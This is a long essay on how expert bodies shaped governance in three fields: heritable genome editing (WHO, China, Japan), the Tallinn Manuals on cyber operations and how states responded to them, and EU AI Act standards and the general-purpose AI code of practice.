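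In July 2019 the WHO's head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, asked regulators everywhere not to allow clinical work on heritable editing until its implications had been properly considered. The WHO's committee published its framework two years later. It covers both somatic and heritable editing and sets out what a country needs to oversee them, including trial registries, ethics review, and ways to report illegal or unsafe research. It also deals with patients and researchers who travel to countries with weaker rules. The framework is not binding. It also does not list acceptable uses, so a health ministry writing a law would need to draw on the academies' 2020 criteria as well.

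China changed its law before the WHO finished its advice. Its Civil Code, adopted in May 2020, requires medical and scientific work on human genes and embryos to obey the law, respect ethics and not endanger health. In December 2020 the legislature amended the criminal code. BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome* quotes the new offence, which covers "the implantation of genetically edited or cloned human embryos into human or animal bodies" and carries a maximum sentence of seven years. BioEdge treats the amendment as a retrospective justification for jailing He Jiankui, but the court had convicted him a year earlier under the old offence.

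The third summit, in London in March 2023, dropped the language of a pathway. Its organisers called heritable editing "unacceptable at this time". Undark quotes their reasons: nobody had established its safety and efficacy, "nor has societal discussion and policy debate been concluded". These reasons restate the two conditions of 2015.

### How many countries prohibit it

*Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) is the fullest survey of national policies. It examined 106 countries and found relevant documents in 96. Of those, 75 prohibited using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy, five of them with exceptions. No country explicitly permitted it.

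Policies on laboratory research were much less settled. The Center for Genetics and Society's *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries* lists 11 countries that permit the editing of embryos, eggs or sperm for research, 23 that prohibit it (four with exceptions), six with unclear policies and 56 with none.

Baylis and colleagues counted guidelines, codes and treaties as well as laws in their total of 75, so a country on the list may have no penalty for breaking its rule, as was the case in Japan at the time. They did not sort the total by date, but Araki and Ishii had found 29 prohibitions by 2014, which suggests that more than a third of the 75 predate the first summit. The real share is probably higher, since the earlier study covered far fewer countries. Nearly all the members of the Oviedo convention, which bans inherited changes, had also joined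 it by then.

Some newer texts take the opposite approach. South Africa's 2024 research ethics guidelines, for example, set conditions for heritable editing research, much as the American committee did in 2017. Lawyers disagree about whether the country's health law, which forbids manipulating embryos for reproductive cloning, also covers editing.

### The ten-year call, the companies and Japan's law

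In May 2025 the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT) called for a 10-year moratorium on heritable genome editing, a clearer halt than the academies had ever agreed to (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). Their members develop somatic treatments, which a scandal over edited babies could damage, so they have a commercial interest as well as a scientific one. They repeated the call in November, after news reports about companies that wanted to edit embryos (ISCT, *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, 2025). In August 2026 *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) made the case again, citing a lack of medical need, unproven safety and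 unresolved questions of ethics and governance.

Several American start-ups have entered the field since 2025. Preventive, whose investors include Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, aims to find out whether newer editing tools can safely correct serious genetic conditions. It has reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics in New York. Origin says it will operate only in the United States. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reports that Origin hopes to show that the benefits of its technology outweigh the risks. Another firm, Bootstrap Bio, focuses its pitch on intelligence and height.

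The science is improving as well. A team under Dieter Egli at Columbia University has tested human embryos with base editing, which rewrites single letters of DNA without cutting both strands. Zimmer (2026) reported in the *New York Times* that Nucleus Genomics, a genetic testing company, will support the next stage because the federal government does not fund research on human embryos. Mosaicism remains a problem, and Egli's group plans to look for ways to avoid it.

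On 17 July 2026, Japan's parliament passed a law against implanting an edited embryo in a person or an animal. Offenders face up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to 10 million yen, or both, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"*. Basic research remains legal, but scientists must submit their plans to the government and wait 60 days. The old guidelines barred implantation but set no penalty, as JST (2025) notes. A government panel had called in 2019 for discussion of a law, after the births in China, but Adnkronos' *Japan Eyes Ban on Gene-Edited Babies* (2025) reports that the government did not pursue the matter until progress in stem-cell research revived it.

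### A norm, or a gap?

This history can be read as academies building a norm that states then enforced. Scientists condemned He Jiankui's experiment almost unanimously, China and Japan made such experiments a crime, and the only known gene-edited babies are the three born from his experiment, the third in 2019.

The laws do not fit this reading well. China's criminal clause and Japan's new law ban implantation outright and contain none of the academies' conditions. Both countries already had guidelines against the practice before 2015, and both reconsidered them because of the births. Most of the older bans in Europe did not result from the summits either. The academies' influence is clearer outside legislation. They gave scientists a shared position to cite in November 2018, and their two conditions from 2015 have shaped expert statements since. This influence was modest, and states would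 probably have punished He Jiankui without it.

An outright "no" from the American committee would probably not have stopped He Jiankui. He was already editing human embryos in the laboratory when the committee's 2017 report came out, and had told his former supervisor at Stanford about the plan early on. He also ignored China's rules, which prohibited the experiment without any conditions. The other reading is that the report's conditional wording left a gap, which he used, and his ethics application did cite the report. If the committee had said no, the hospital's reviewers would not have had that reassuring citation.

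He Jiankui succeeded mainly because the Chinese rules carried weak penalties and the people who knew had no obvious place to report him. Chinese law has dealt with the weak penalties, but the reporting problem is mostly unsolved, and better-worded criteria would not help with it.

The wording matters more for the companies, which work openly and can design a product to fit the criteria. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who advises Preventive, told Undark that editing should begin with couples whose embryos would all inherit a serious disease, which is close to the 2020 commission's position. If it proved safe, Amato would extend it to couples with some healthy embryos, such as those in which the woman is older and produces very few. Current methods edit an embryo before anyone can test it, so clinics would have to edit the healthy ones too, which the commission's third criterion forbids.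 Fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States would be eligible, so any company that depends on American customers will have a strong reason to ask for that criterion to be relaxed.

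## Cyber operations: the Tallinn Manuals and what states made of them

The lawyers who wrote the Tallinn Manuals tried to show how existing international law applied to cyber operations, which states were already conducting in secret, whereas the academies had set conditions for a practice that almost nobody had tried.

In spring 2007 Estonia moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn, its capital. For weeks afterwards, floods of internet traffic knocked Estonian government, bank and newspaper websites offline. Estonian officials blamed Russia, which denied involvement. In 2010 researchers discovered Stuxnet, a program that had damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. American and Israeli agencies are widely thought to have written it.

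### Old treaties and secret operations

The UN Charter of 1945 prohibits the "use of force" but does not define it, so lawyers could argue either way about whether a blackout caused by malware counted. The Budapest Convention of 2001 requires its members to punish hackers, but does not regulate what states do to each other.

Customary law was also hard to identify, because attackers denied their operations and victims often kept quiet to avoid revealing what they could detect. Schmitt and Vihul, two lawyers who worked on the manuals, acknowledged that few international rules deal specifically with cyber activities.

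Governments also disagreed about whether they needed new rules. Russia, China and two Central Asian states proposed a code of conduct at the UN in 2011. Western governments disliked its broad duty to cooperate against terrorism, separatism and extremism, and thought existing law was enough. In June 2013 a group of officials from 15 states, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed in a UN report that international law applied to cyberspace. The report came three months after the first Tallinn Manual and did not settle how the law applied.

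### From San Remo to Tallinn

The experts had a model in the San Remo Manual of 1994, a restatement of the law of naval warfare. Most treaties on the subject dated from 1907, before navies relied on submarines, aircraft and missiles. Between 1988 and 1994, the International Institute of Humanitarian Law, in the Italian town of San Remo, brought together lawyers and naval officers, who took part as individuals, to write the manual and an explanation of each part. It never became a treaty, but Britain drew heavily on it for its 2004 military manual, and a UN panel consulted it when examining Israel's 2010 interception of a flotilla bound for Gaza.

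The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) opened in Tallinn in 2008. NATO accredits the centre, but its sponsoring countries fund and staff it, and it is not part of NATO's command structure. In 2009 it invited Michael Schmitt, a professor at the US Naval War College, to direct a cyber version of the San Remo project. He assembled about twenty lawyers and technical specialists. NATO, US Cyber Command and the International Committee of the Red Cross sent observers, who could speak but not vote.

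According to CESCUBE's *Revisiting Tallinn Manual 2.0 and Cyber Governance*, the "black letter rules" needed the experts' unanimous agreement and were meant to state existing law. A commentary below each rule explains the experts' reasoning and records their disagreements. Because the rules needed unanimity, they are short and general, and most of the difficult questions ended up in the commentary.

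The first edition, published in 2013, had 95 rules and covered only the most severe operations, those that amount to a use of force or take place during armed conflict. The second, written by 19 experts and published in 2017, had 154 rules. As CCDCOE's *Tallinn Manual* explains, this edition added the more common incidents that fall below those thresholds, and branches of law such as human rights, diplomacy and the law of the sea.

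The Dutch government arranged for states to comment on drafts of the second edition. Lawfare's *Tallinn 2.0* reports that legal advisers from more than 35 states attended one consultation meeting, held alongside a conference in the Netherlands in 2015. The advisers had no vote, and the experts did not have to accept their suggestions. But officials like these would later write their governments' positions, so the meetings brought the private draft directly to foreign ministries.

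### When a cyber operation violates sovereignty

Rule 4 of the second edition prohibits a state from conducting cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty. The experts based it partly on cases unrelated to computers. In 1949, for example, the International Court of Justice held that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty when its navy swept mines in Albanian waters without permission in 1946.

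Under the commentary, an operation can breach the rule by its effects on the target's territory or by interfering with its government. The experts divided territorial effects by severity:

- Physical damage or injury is a breach. Most of the experts agreed on this.
- Loss of functionality can also be a breach, for instance when malware ruins computers so badly that the owner has to replace parts. The experts could not agree exactly how much loss was enough.
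- They reached no agreement on anything less, such as deleting data, slowing a network or planting malware that does nothing yet.

Even if it causes no damage, an operation breaches the rule if it disrupts or usurps functions that only a state performs, such as holding elections or collecting taxes. For example, police who remotely search a computer abroad without consent usurp the other state's power to enforce its law. Most of the experts did not regard remote spying as a breach in itself.

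The rule matters most for how a victim may respond. Any state may take unfriendly but lawful steps, such as expelling diplomats. A state that has suffered a breach of international law may also take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make the offender stop. If low-level hacking breaches no rule, its victim cannot use countermeasures, and states that conduct such hacking are freer to continue.

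Britain rejected Rule 4 on 23 May 2018. Jeremy Wright, the attorney general, accepted that sovereignty is a fundamental principle, but said he could not derive from it a specific prohibition on cyber operations. In his government's view, an operation that does not amount to force is unlawful only if it is a prohibited intervention, meaning that it coerces another state in matters that state is entitled to decide for itself. Three months earlier, British ministers had said that NotPetya, destructive malware released in 2017, showed Russia's disregard for Ukrainian sovereignty. The two statements are compatible if sovereignty is only a principle, but the NotPetya statement would be more natural from a government that thought sovereignty was a rule.

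In 2019 France's armed forces ministry took the opposite position to Britain's, announcing that a cyber attack by another state on French systems, or one with effects on French territory, breaches French sovereignty. The Dutch government broadly endorsed Rule 4 that year, citing the manual. Germany largely endorsed it in 2021 for physical effects, but excluded negligible ones. A lawyer for the US Defense Department took a position close to Britain's in 2020.

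In January 2024 the African Union adopted the strictest position. The Union considers any unauthorised access by a state to computer systems on another state's territory unlawful, and rejects any minimum threshold of harm. The table applies these views to five operations by a foreign state.

| Operation | Tallinn experts, 2017 | Britain, 2018 | France, 2019 | African Union, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
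| Malware wrecks a power station | Breach | Unlawful as force or intervention, not as a breach of sovereignty | Breach | Breach |
| Malware ruins a company's computers | Usually a breach | Lawful unless coercive | Breach | Breach |
| An attack takes a news site offline for a day | No agreement | Lawful unless coercive | Breach | Breach if it involved access to local systems |
| Hackers alter an election count | Breach | Unlawful as intervention | Breach | Breach |
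| Spies copy a ministry's emails | Usually no breach | Lawful unless coercive | Possible breach | Breach |

Wrecking the power station and altering the election count are unlawful under all four readings, though Britain's reasons differ from the others'. The readings differ most on routine intrusions, which are the most common kind.

People who agree that sovereignty is a rule can still disagree about what counts as a breach. In February 2022 the Estonian government invited lawyers and officials from the centre's member and partner countries to discuss the question. The Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Tallinn Workshops on International Law and Cyber Operations* (2023) summarises the discussion without naming speakers. Some participants thought that remote access with malicious intent was enough for a breach. Others wanted a loss of functionality, or effects on the victim's territory.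 They could not say whether installing malware without activating it would count.

### A rule book on the shelf

In *A Rule Book on the Shelf?* (2018), Dan Efrony, a former chief legal officer of the Israeli military, and Yuval Shany, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, tested whether states used the manuals. They chose 11 cyber operations that took place after the first edition appeared, so the governments involved could have consulted it. They could study only operations that had become public, including the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures and the theft of emails from the US Democratic Party in 2016.

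For each incident, they compared what the states said and did with what the Tallinn rules would lead a lawyer to expect. A victim state that followed the manual would identify the state responsible, name the rule it had broken and choose a lawful response. Governments seldom did all of this. After the Sony attack, for example, President Obama blamed North Korea but called the attack "cyber-vandalism", which is not a legal category. The United States then imposed sanctions, which did not require it to prove a breach of international law.

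Efrony and Shany concluded that it was unclear whether states were ready to accept the Tallinn rules, and that states differed in how much legal certainty they wanted. States treated international law as optional in this field and often dealt with attacks without relying on it. But Efrony and Shany thought the rules could gain support because governments increasingly needed to respond to attacks together, which is easier if they agree about what the attacker did wrong.

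The study is good evidence that the manuals did not govern how states behaved in a crisis before 2018. It is weaker evidence that states rejected the rules, because governments had other reasons to avoid legal language. Citing a rule might have revealed their sources, committed them to a response or restricted their own operations. The study also covers eleven publicised incidents, so it cannot show how often a ministry's lawyers blocked a planned operation after reading the manual.

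### The positions states have published

Since 2018 many more governments have explained how they interpret the law. In August 2020 the Lieber Institute's *Noteworthy Releases of International Cyber Law Positions* named Australia, France, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States as notable examples. In 2025 the Cyber Law Toolkit, a public database, listed national positions from 35 states, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Cyber Law Toolkit 2025 Update Strengthens Global Legal Framework for Cybersecurity*. Khotcholava (2026), in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, reported for the UN's disarmament research institute that the number was 37 by October 2026, which is fewer than one in five UN members.

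The regional statements cover many more countries. The EU adopted a declaration on behalf of its 27 members on 18 November 2024. That declaration and the African Union's common position together cover 81 of the UN's 193 members, including many that have published no position of their own. Mohamed Helal, an Egyptian law professor, led the drafting for the African Union. As with the Tallinn Manuals, an expert did much of the writing, but states then adopted the result.

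Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu surveyed NATO members' positions in 2026 in a study for the CCDCOE. ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations* reports that 17 of the 32 allies had published national positions by early 2026 and that the EU declaration covered ten more. Only Albania, Iceland, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Turkey had published nothing. On several points the survey's findings can be compared with the second edition of the manual:

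| Subject | Manual, 2017 | NATO allies, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | A rule that states can breach | Most agree; Britain does not, with some American support |
| Use of force | Depends on scale and effects | All judge by effects |
| Attack in wartime | Reasonably expected to cause injury, death, damage or destruction | The same definition |
| Knowingly letting others attack from one's territory | A breach of a duty | Most agree; Britain and the United States see no binding duty yet |
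| Deleting civilian data in wartime | Most experts thought data was not an "object" that the law protects from attack | Unsettled |

The wartime definition of a cyber attack is the clearest case of states adopting the experts' wording. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines attacks as "acts of violence", which fits malware badly. The first edition of the Tallinn Manual used a test of expected harm instead, and the allies now use almost the same words. The test for force is weaker evidence of the experts' influence, because they took the phrase "scale and effects" from a 1986 judgment of the International Court of Justice, which governments could have used directly.

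Some states have set out their own positions by disagreeing with the manual. In its 2019 document, France rejected the experts' definition of an attack as too narrow, because France also counts operations that temporarily stop a system from working. The manual still influenced France, in the sense that the government settled its own view by responding to the private draft. Ingber's *Interpretation Catalysts in Cyberspace* describes the Tallinn process as one of the events that force officials to take a position on a rule and so affect the position they take.

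States would probably have published some of these positions anyway. In 2018 the UN General Assembly set up a new group of government experts and asked for members' national views to accompany the group's report, and 15 governments supplied them in 2021. The manuals did not prompt that request, but they gave those governments a numbered list of questions and a set of answers to accept or reject.

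The people behind the manuals also helped states write their own legal positions. The CCDCOE maintains the Cyber Law Toolkit with the University of Exeter and the Czech cyber security agency. It also worked with Exeter and the Estonian and Japanese foreign ministries to produce a handbook for governments drafting their first position (University of Exeter, *New crucial guidance to empower nations to develop legal positions*). Before the EU adopted a common position, Osula, Kasper and Kajander's *EU Common Position on International Law and Cyberspace* examined the prospects for one. Kasper now heads the centre's law branch.

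The legal weight of a government's published position on cyber operations is uncertain. It might be evidence of customary law, a guide to interpreting a treaty or only a statement of policy, and governments often do not specify which. *States urged to clarify legal weight of cyber positions*, in Scottish Legal News, reports on a study that urged them to do so.

### Whether states follow the rules

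States have continued to conduct operations that the experts would call unlawful. An hour before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, an attack on the satellite company Viasat disabled tens of thousands of modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It also cut the remote link to about 5,800 German wind turbines. Many customers needed new modems, so the attack probably caused a loss of functionality under Rule 4 in both Germany and Ukraine. Western governments attributed the attack to Russia that May.

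Western states also carry out the kinds of cyber operations on which the Tallinn experts disagreed. On the day of the 2018 midterm elections, US Cyber Command reportedly cut off internet access at the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran online influence campaigns. This would breach Russian sovereignty under the test France adopted the following year, but on the British view it would do so only if it was coercive.

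States have complied better with the prohibition on force, though they had other reasons to avoid war. No state is known to have used a cyber operation alone to kill large numbers of people in another country.

### Western experts, a NATO sponsor and the state of the law

Most of the first group of experts came from NATO countries, and nearly all the rest came from close partners. Critics worried that such a narrow group would present its own governments' view as universal law. For the second edition, the centre added experts from China, Japan, Thailand and Belarus and consulted states outside the alliance, but most of the experts were still Western. The experts also had more power than the governments consulted, because an expert's vote could block a rule and a government could only comment.

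The positions states later took suggest that the group's original membership affected the outcome. The African Union's refusal to accept a minimum threshold reflects the interests of states that are targeted by cyber operations more often than they conduct them. China and Iran also take a broad view of sovereignty. A group with more members from those regions might not have been unanimous about leaving low-level intrusions to the commentary.

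NATO's sponsorship also raised suspicion, especially in Russia, where officials complained that a manual on cyber warfare made such warfare more acceptable. The CCDCOE replies that both editions represent only their authors' views. Defense Daily's *Cyber Center Facilitates Updated Manual On How International Law Applies* likewise described the second edition as an academic study. However, NATO does not always distance itself from the centre's legal work, which a page by NATO Allied Command Transformation presents under the heading "Shaping International Law for Cyberspace".

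Rule 4 is the best evidence against the charge that the manual served NATO's interests. It would restrict two of the alliance's strongest cyber forces, those of the United States and Britain, which is presumably one reason neither country accepts it. The charge is more plausible when applied to the project's starting point, because restating existing law supported the Western argument that the world did not need a new treaty.

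The most difficult criticism is that the experts made law while claiming to describe it. They said that their rules reflected the law at the time of writing, which Boer's *Lex Lata Comes with a Date* places in June 2012 for the first edition. Almost no state had then explained in public how the law applied to cyber operations. When the experts extended a judgment about minesweepers to malware, they were arguing for what the law should be taken to mean, even if the argument was a good one. They presented it as settled law, which made it easier for officials to cite without noticing that the experts had chosen an interpretation.

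The experts' defenders can answer that interpretation always works like this, and that the commentary shows where the group was unsure. A court could use the manual only as an aid to finding the law, like any expert text, and Britain's rejection shows how easily a government can disagree. Schmitt and Vihul put the responsibility on states, warning in 2014 that governments that stayed silent would "surrender their interpretive prerogative to academia", as quoted in CCDCOE's *Development of new international law to govern cyber "doubtful"*. The warning was fair at the time, and it is partly why so many governments have since published their views.

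### The third edition

Schmitt is also directing the third edition, with Marko Milanovic of the University of Reading as a co-general editor. Schmitt told the university that states were "taking stands through their pronouncements and practice" on how the law governs cyber activities, which made the second edition out of date.

This time the CCDCOE opened the drafting more widely, letting experts anywhere suggest changes to the 2017 rules and commentary through an online tool. Specialists have also contributed on particular subjects. In June 2025 the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice announced that two of its members had contributed on the peaceful settlement of disputes (*Professor Philippa Webb and Harriet Moynihan contribute to Tallinn Manual*, 2025).

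According to the timetable given at the 2022 workshop, the editors would consult states in 2024 and 2025, finish the manuscript in 2026 and publish in 2027. The Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs also recorded that the new edition might cover trade, investment and environmental law, and that it would be "academic work, not law". The edition had not appeared by early December 2026, and the contributor profile *Marko Milanovic* at Just Security still describes the project as ongoing.

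In 2013 the experts could write rules where states had said little, but the third group will have to deal with dozens of governments that have contradicted one another in writing. On sovereignty, the group could unanimously keep Rule 4 and set out the African, French and British readings in the commentary. That would be more accurate than the 2017 text, but it would still not give ministries a threshold for violations.

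The official talks are unlikely to produce agreement soon on how international law applies to cyber operations. A UN working group open to all member states finished five years of discussion in July 2025 with that question still among its most disputed subjects. The dispute has passed to the group's permanent successor, the Global Mechanism.

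## AI: technical standards and the EU's code of practice

The Tallinn experts wrote rules where governments had said little in public, but with AI the European Union passed a law first and then asked engineers to work out how companies could comply. The main duties in the AI Act of 2024 cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and general-purpose models like those behind chatbots. These duties are short and general. Technical standards will supply the detail for high-risk systems, and a code of practice supplies it for the models.

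### The IEEE's earlier attempt

Engineers began writing ethical rules for AI years before the Act. In 2016 the IEEE, an international engineers' association with more than 400,000 members, started an initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems. Several hundred volunteers, taking part as individuals, published two drafts of *Ethically Aligned Design* for comment and a first full edition in March 2019. That edition has eight general principles, including human rights, well-being, transparency and accountability.

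These principles were too broad for designers to test a product against, so the IEEE began turning them into standards. IEEE 7000, published in 2021, describes how a design team can ask the people a system will affect what they value, rank the answers, and turn them into requirements that can be checked.

The best evidence that this work influenced the EU is that Raja Chatila, the French robotics researcher who chaired the IEEE initiative, also sat on the expert group that wrote the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. The AI Act's preamble refers to those guidelines. Similarities in content are weak evidence of influence, because dozens of companies, governments and associations published similar lists of principles in those years. An IEEE standard cannot gain special legal status under the Act, because EU law recognises only three European standards bodies: CEN, CENELEC (for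 electrical engineering) and ETSI (for telecommunications).

### How ISO and IEC make an AI standard

ISO and its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), run a joint committee on information technology. Its AI subcommittee, SC 42, first met in 2018. A standard usually takes two to three years to develop. The examples below show where several projects stood in February 2026, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce.

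1. **Proposal.** National standards bodies vote on whether to start a project. They had just approved one on testing large language models and were voting on another about teams of people and machines.
2. **Working draft.** A group of experts writes the text. National bodies nominate the experts, who then speak for themselves.
3. **Committee draft.** National bodies send comments and the experts answer them, until they reach consensus. ISO defines this as the absence of sustained opposition on substantial issues, so it does not require unanimity. A framework for certifying AI systems had passed this stage.
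4. **Enquiry.** All the national bodies can now vote, under the two-thirds rule that applies to any ISO draft. Guidance on human oversight of AI was out for a ballot.
5. **Final vote and publication.** The committee can skip the final vote if the enquiry leads to no technical changes. Members review each standard at least every five years.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the subcommittee's best-known standard. It covers the way an organisation manages AI and applies to those that develop, sell or use it. The organisation must:

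- decide which of its AI activities the management system covers;
- have its top managers adopt an AI policy and assign responsibility for it;
- assess the risks, choose controls, compare them with a list of 38 in an annex, and justify any it leaves out;
- assess what its AI systems could do to individuals, groups and society;
- keep records, audit itself and correct failures.

An outside auditor can certify that an organisation does all this, and Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate. The certificate covers the organisation's procedures. It does not show that any particular system is accurate or safe, so two companies that accept very different levels of risk could both hold one.

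The European Commission considered whether the ISO/IEC 42001 standard could support Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. It told the EU's Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had found the standard unsuitable because of "foundational differences" over the concept of risk. ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which can include a threat to a company's own plans. The Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. European engineers therefore wrote a separate standard for Article 17.

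International work may still enter EU law by another route. SC 42 has led the drafting, in parallel with the Europeans, of a standard on logging (the records an AI system keeps of its own operation). If the Commission approves it, the standard could support Article 12 of the Act.

### How the AI Act gives standards force

Under Article 40 of the EU's AI Act, regulators must presume that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements if it conforms to a harmonised standard that covers them. European standards bodies write these standards at the European Commission's request. The presumption applies only once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's *Official Journal*, a condition the Commission repeated in its request to the standards bodies.

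A company may ignore the standard, but then it has to prove by other means that it complies. A company that sells face recognition, for example, must bring in an outside assessor unless it has applied harmonised standards in full.

The EU has used this method since 1985 for products such as machinery and toys. Its laws refer to standards that engineers write, own and usually sell, whereas officials copied the ICRP's dose limits into law. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards are part of EU law, and that the Commission has to monitor closely how the standards bodies write them.

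CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Experts draft the texts and 34 national members vote on them. The members include Britain's standards body, so Britain still has a vote on how companies comply with the EU's AI law, despite having left the EU.

### From Article 9 to a draft standard

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage the system's risks to health, safety and fundamental rights for as long as it is in use. Any risk that remains after the provider has taken precautions must be "judged to be acceptable", but the Act does not define "acceptable".

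CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard sent to the national members in May, is meant to fill in the detail. It takes many definitions almost word for word from the Act, including those of "AI system" and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Here the experts plainly copied the legislature, whereas in most of the earlier cases historians have to ask whether states copied the experts.

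Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Under the draft it would work roughly as follows:

1. Management sets criteria for acceptable risk. It might decide that the software may not shortlist qualified women at a rate more than five percentage points below that of qualified men.
2. The company describes the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, such as an employer who rejects everyone below a certain score without reading their applications.
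3. It identifies hazards and traces how each could lead to harm. If most past recruits were men, for example, the software might learn to mark down women's applications.
4. It estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, and compares the result with its criteria.
5. It tests the system according to a written plan.
6. It reduces the risks in a set order of preference. In the Act this starts with the design and ends with informing and training the customer.
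7. It evaluates the risk that remains, and keeps collecting information after the software goes on sale.

The company chose the five points in step 1 itself, and a competitor could choose ten. The draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels", a phrase that also appears in ISO 14971, the established standard for medical devices. Leaving the level open makes sense because no single figure would suit both a hiring tool and a system that controls a power grid. But the Act left it to the standard to define "acceptable", and the draft leaves that to the company.

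### Missed deadlines and a later law

The Commission first asked for the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed both that deadline and an extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service last updated in October 2026. Commission officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together.

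In his newsletter, Adam Leon Smith blames the committee's size and diversity and the novelty of the subject, since the EU wanted standards in areas that had no established good practice. Size is a plausible factor, since about 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the committee's November 2025 meeting, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures that October. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards ready by the end of 2026.

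The quality management standard shows how long the remaining steps can take:

- The draft went out for public enquiry on 30 October 2025, according to the catalogue entry for CEN's *prEN 18286* (2025).
- The enquiry closed at the end of January 2026. The draft failed on both counts that matter, the number of countries in favour and the share of the population they represent, and it attracted 1,288 comments.
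- Experts met in London for five days in March to deal with objections to the proposed changes.
- A formal vote closed on 11 June, according to the entry for CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).
- CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard, EN 18286, on 12 July. It gained its legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission's decision to cite it took effect, as Digital Policy Alert (2026) records.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) promotes the standard with the line "This standard changes everything." As of October 2026, EN 18286 was the only harmonised standard for the AI Act. Drafts on cybersecurity (CEN's *prEN 18282*, 2026) and on logging, transparency and human oversight (CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, 2026) reached the enquiry stage in May. In Germany, the comment period on the risk management draft did not end until 11 November.

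Companies had meanwhile been preparing for standards they could not yet use. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) reports how 23 organisations developing AI, including the French company Mistral and the German defence company Helsing, said they were coping.

The EU responded to the engineers' late standards by postponing part of the AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites the delay as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. It moved the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

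Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and that the EU has only gained time. Raposo, a law professor, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Supporters of the Act's requirements might still agree that the EU has only gained time, because the new dates help only if the committee meets them. The Omnibus is also likely to add to the committee's workload, because its preamble calls for the Commission to request further standards for products that fall under both the AI Act and older safety laws.

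### The code of practice for general-purpose AI

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, long before technical standards could be ready. Every provider must document its model and have a copyright policy. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, must also assess and reduce severe dangers. The Act required the Commission's AI Office to encourage the drafting of a code of practice that spells out these duties.

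The office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of machine learning, chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk. Nearly a thousand people from companies, universities, civil society and public authorities joined the opening meeting on 30 September 2024. Participants commented on each draft, but the chairs decided what to change and nobody voted on the text. Companies that build the models also had separate workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that tracks lobbying, criticised these workshops as privileged access.

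| Version | Date | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | An outline with many open questions; large-scale discrimination on the list of systemic risks |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | Detailed commitments, with indicators for measuring whether companies kept them |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | Shorter, with most indicators gone; discrimination moved to a list of risks for companies to consider |
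| Final code | 10 July 2025 | Twelve commitments in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security |

Under the final code, providers of the most capable models must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Some members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested when the third draft made checks for discrimination and other rights violations optional. The chairs kept the narrower list, but the final code also tells companies to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

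More than twenty companies had signed the code by early August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. No large Chinese developer was among the first signatories. The code is signed by companies, whereas the Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention is a treaty signed by states.

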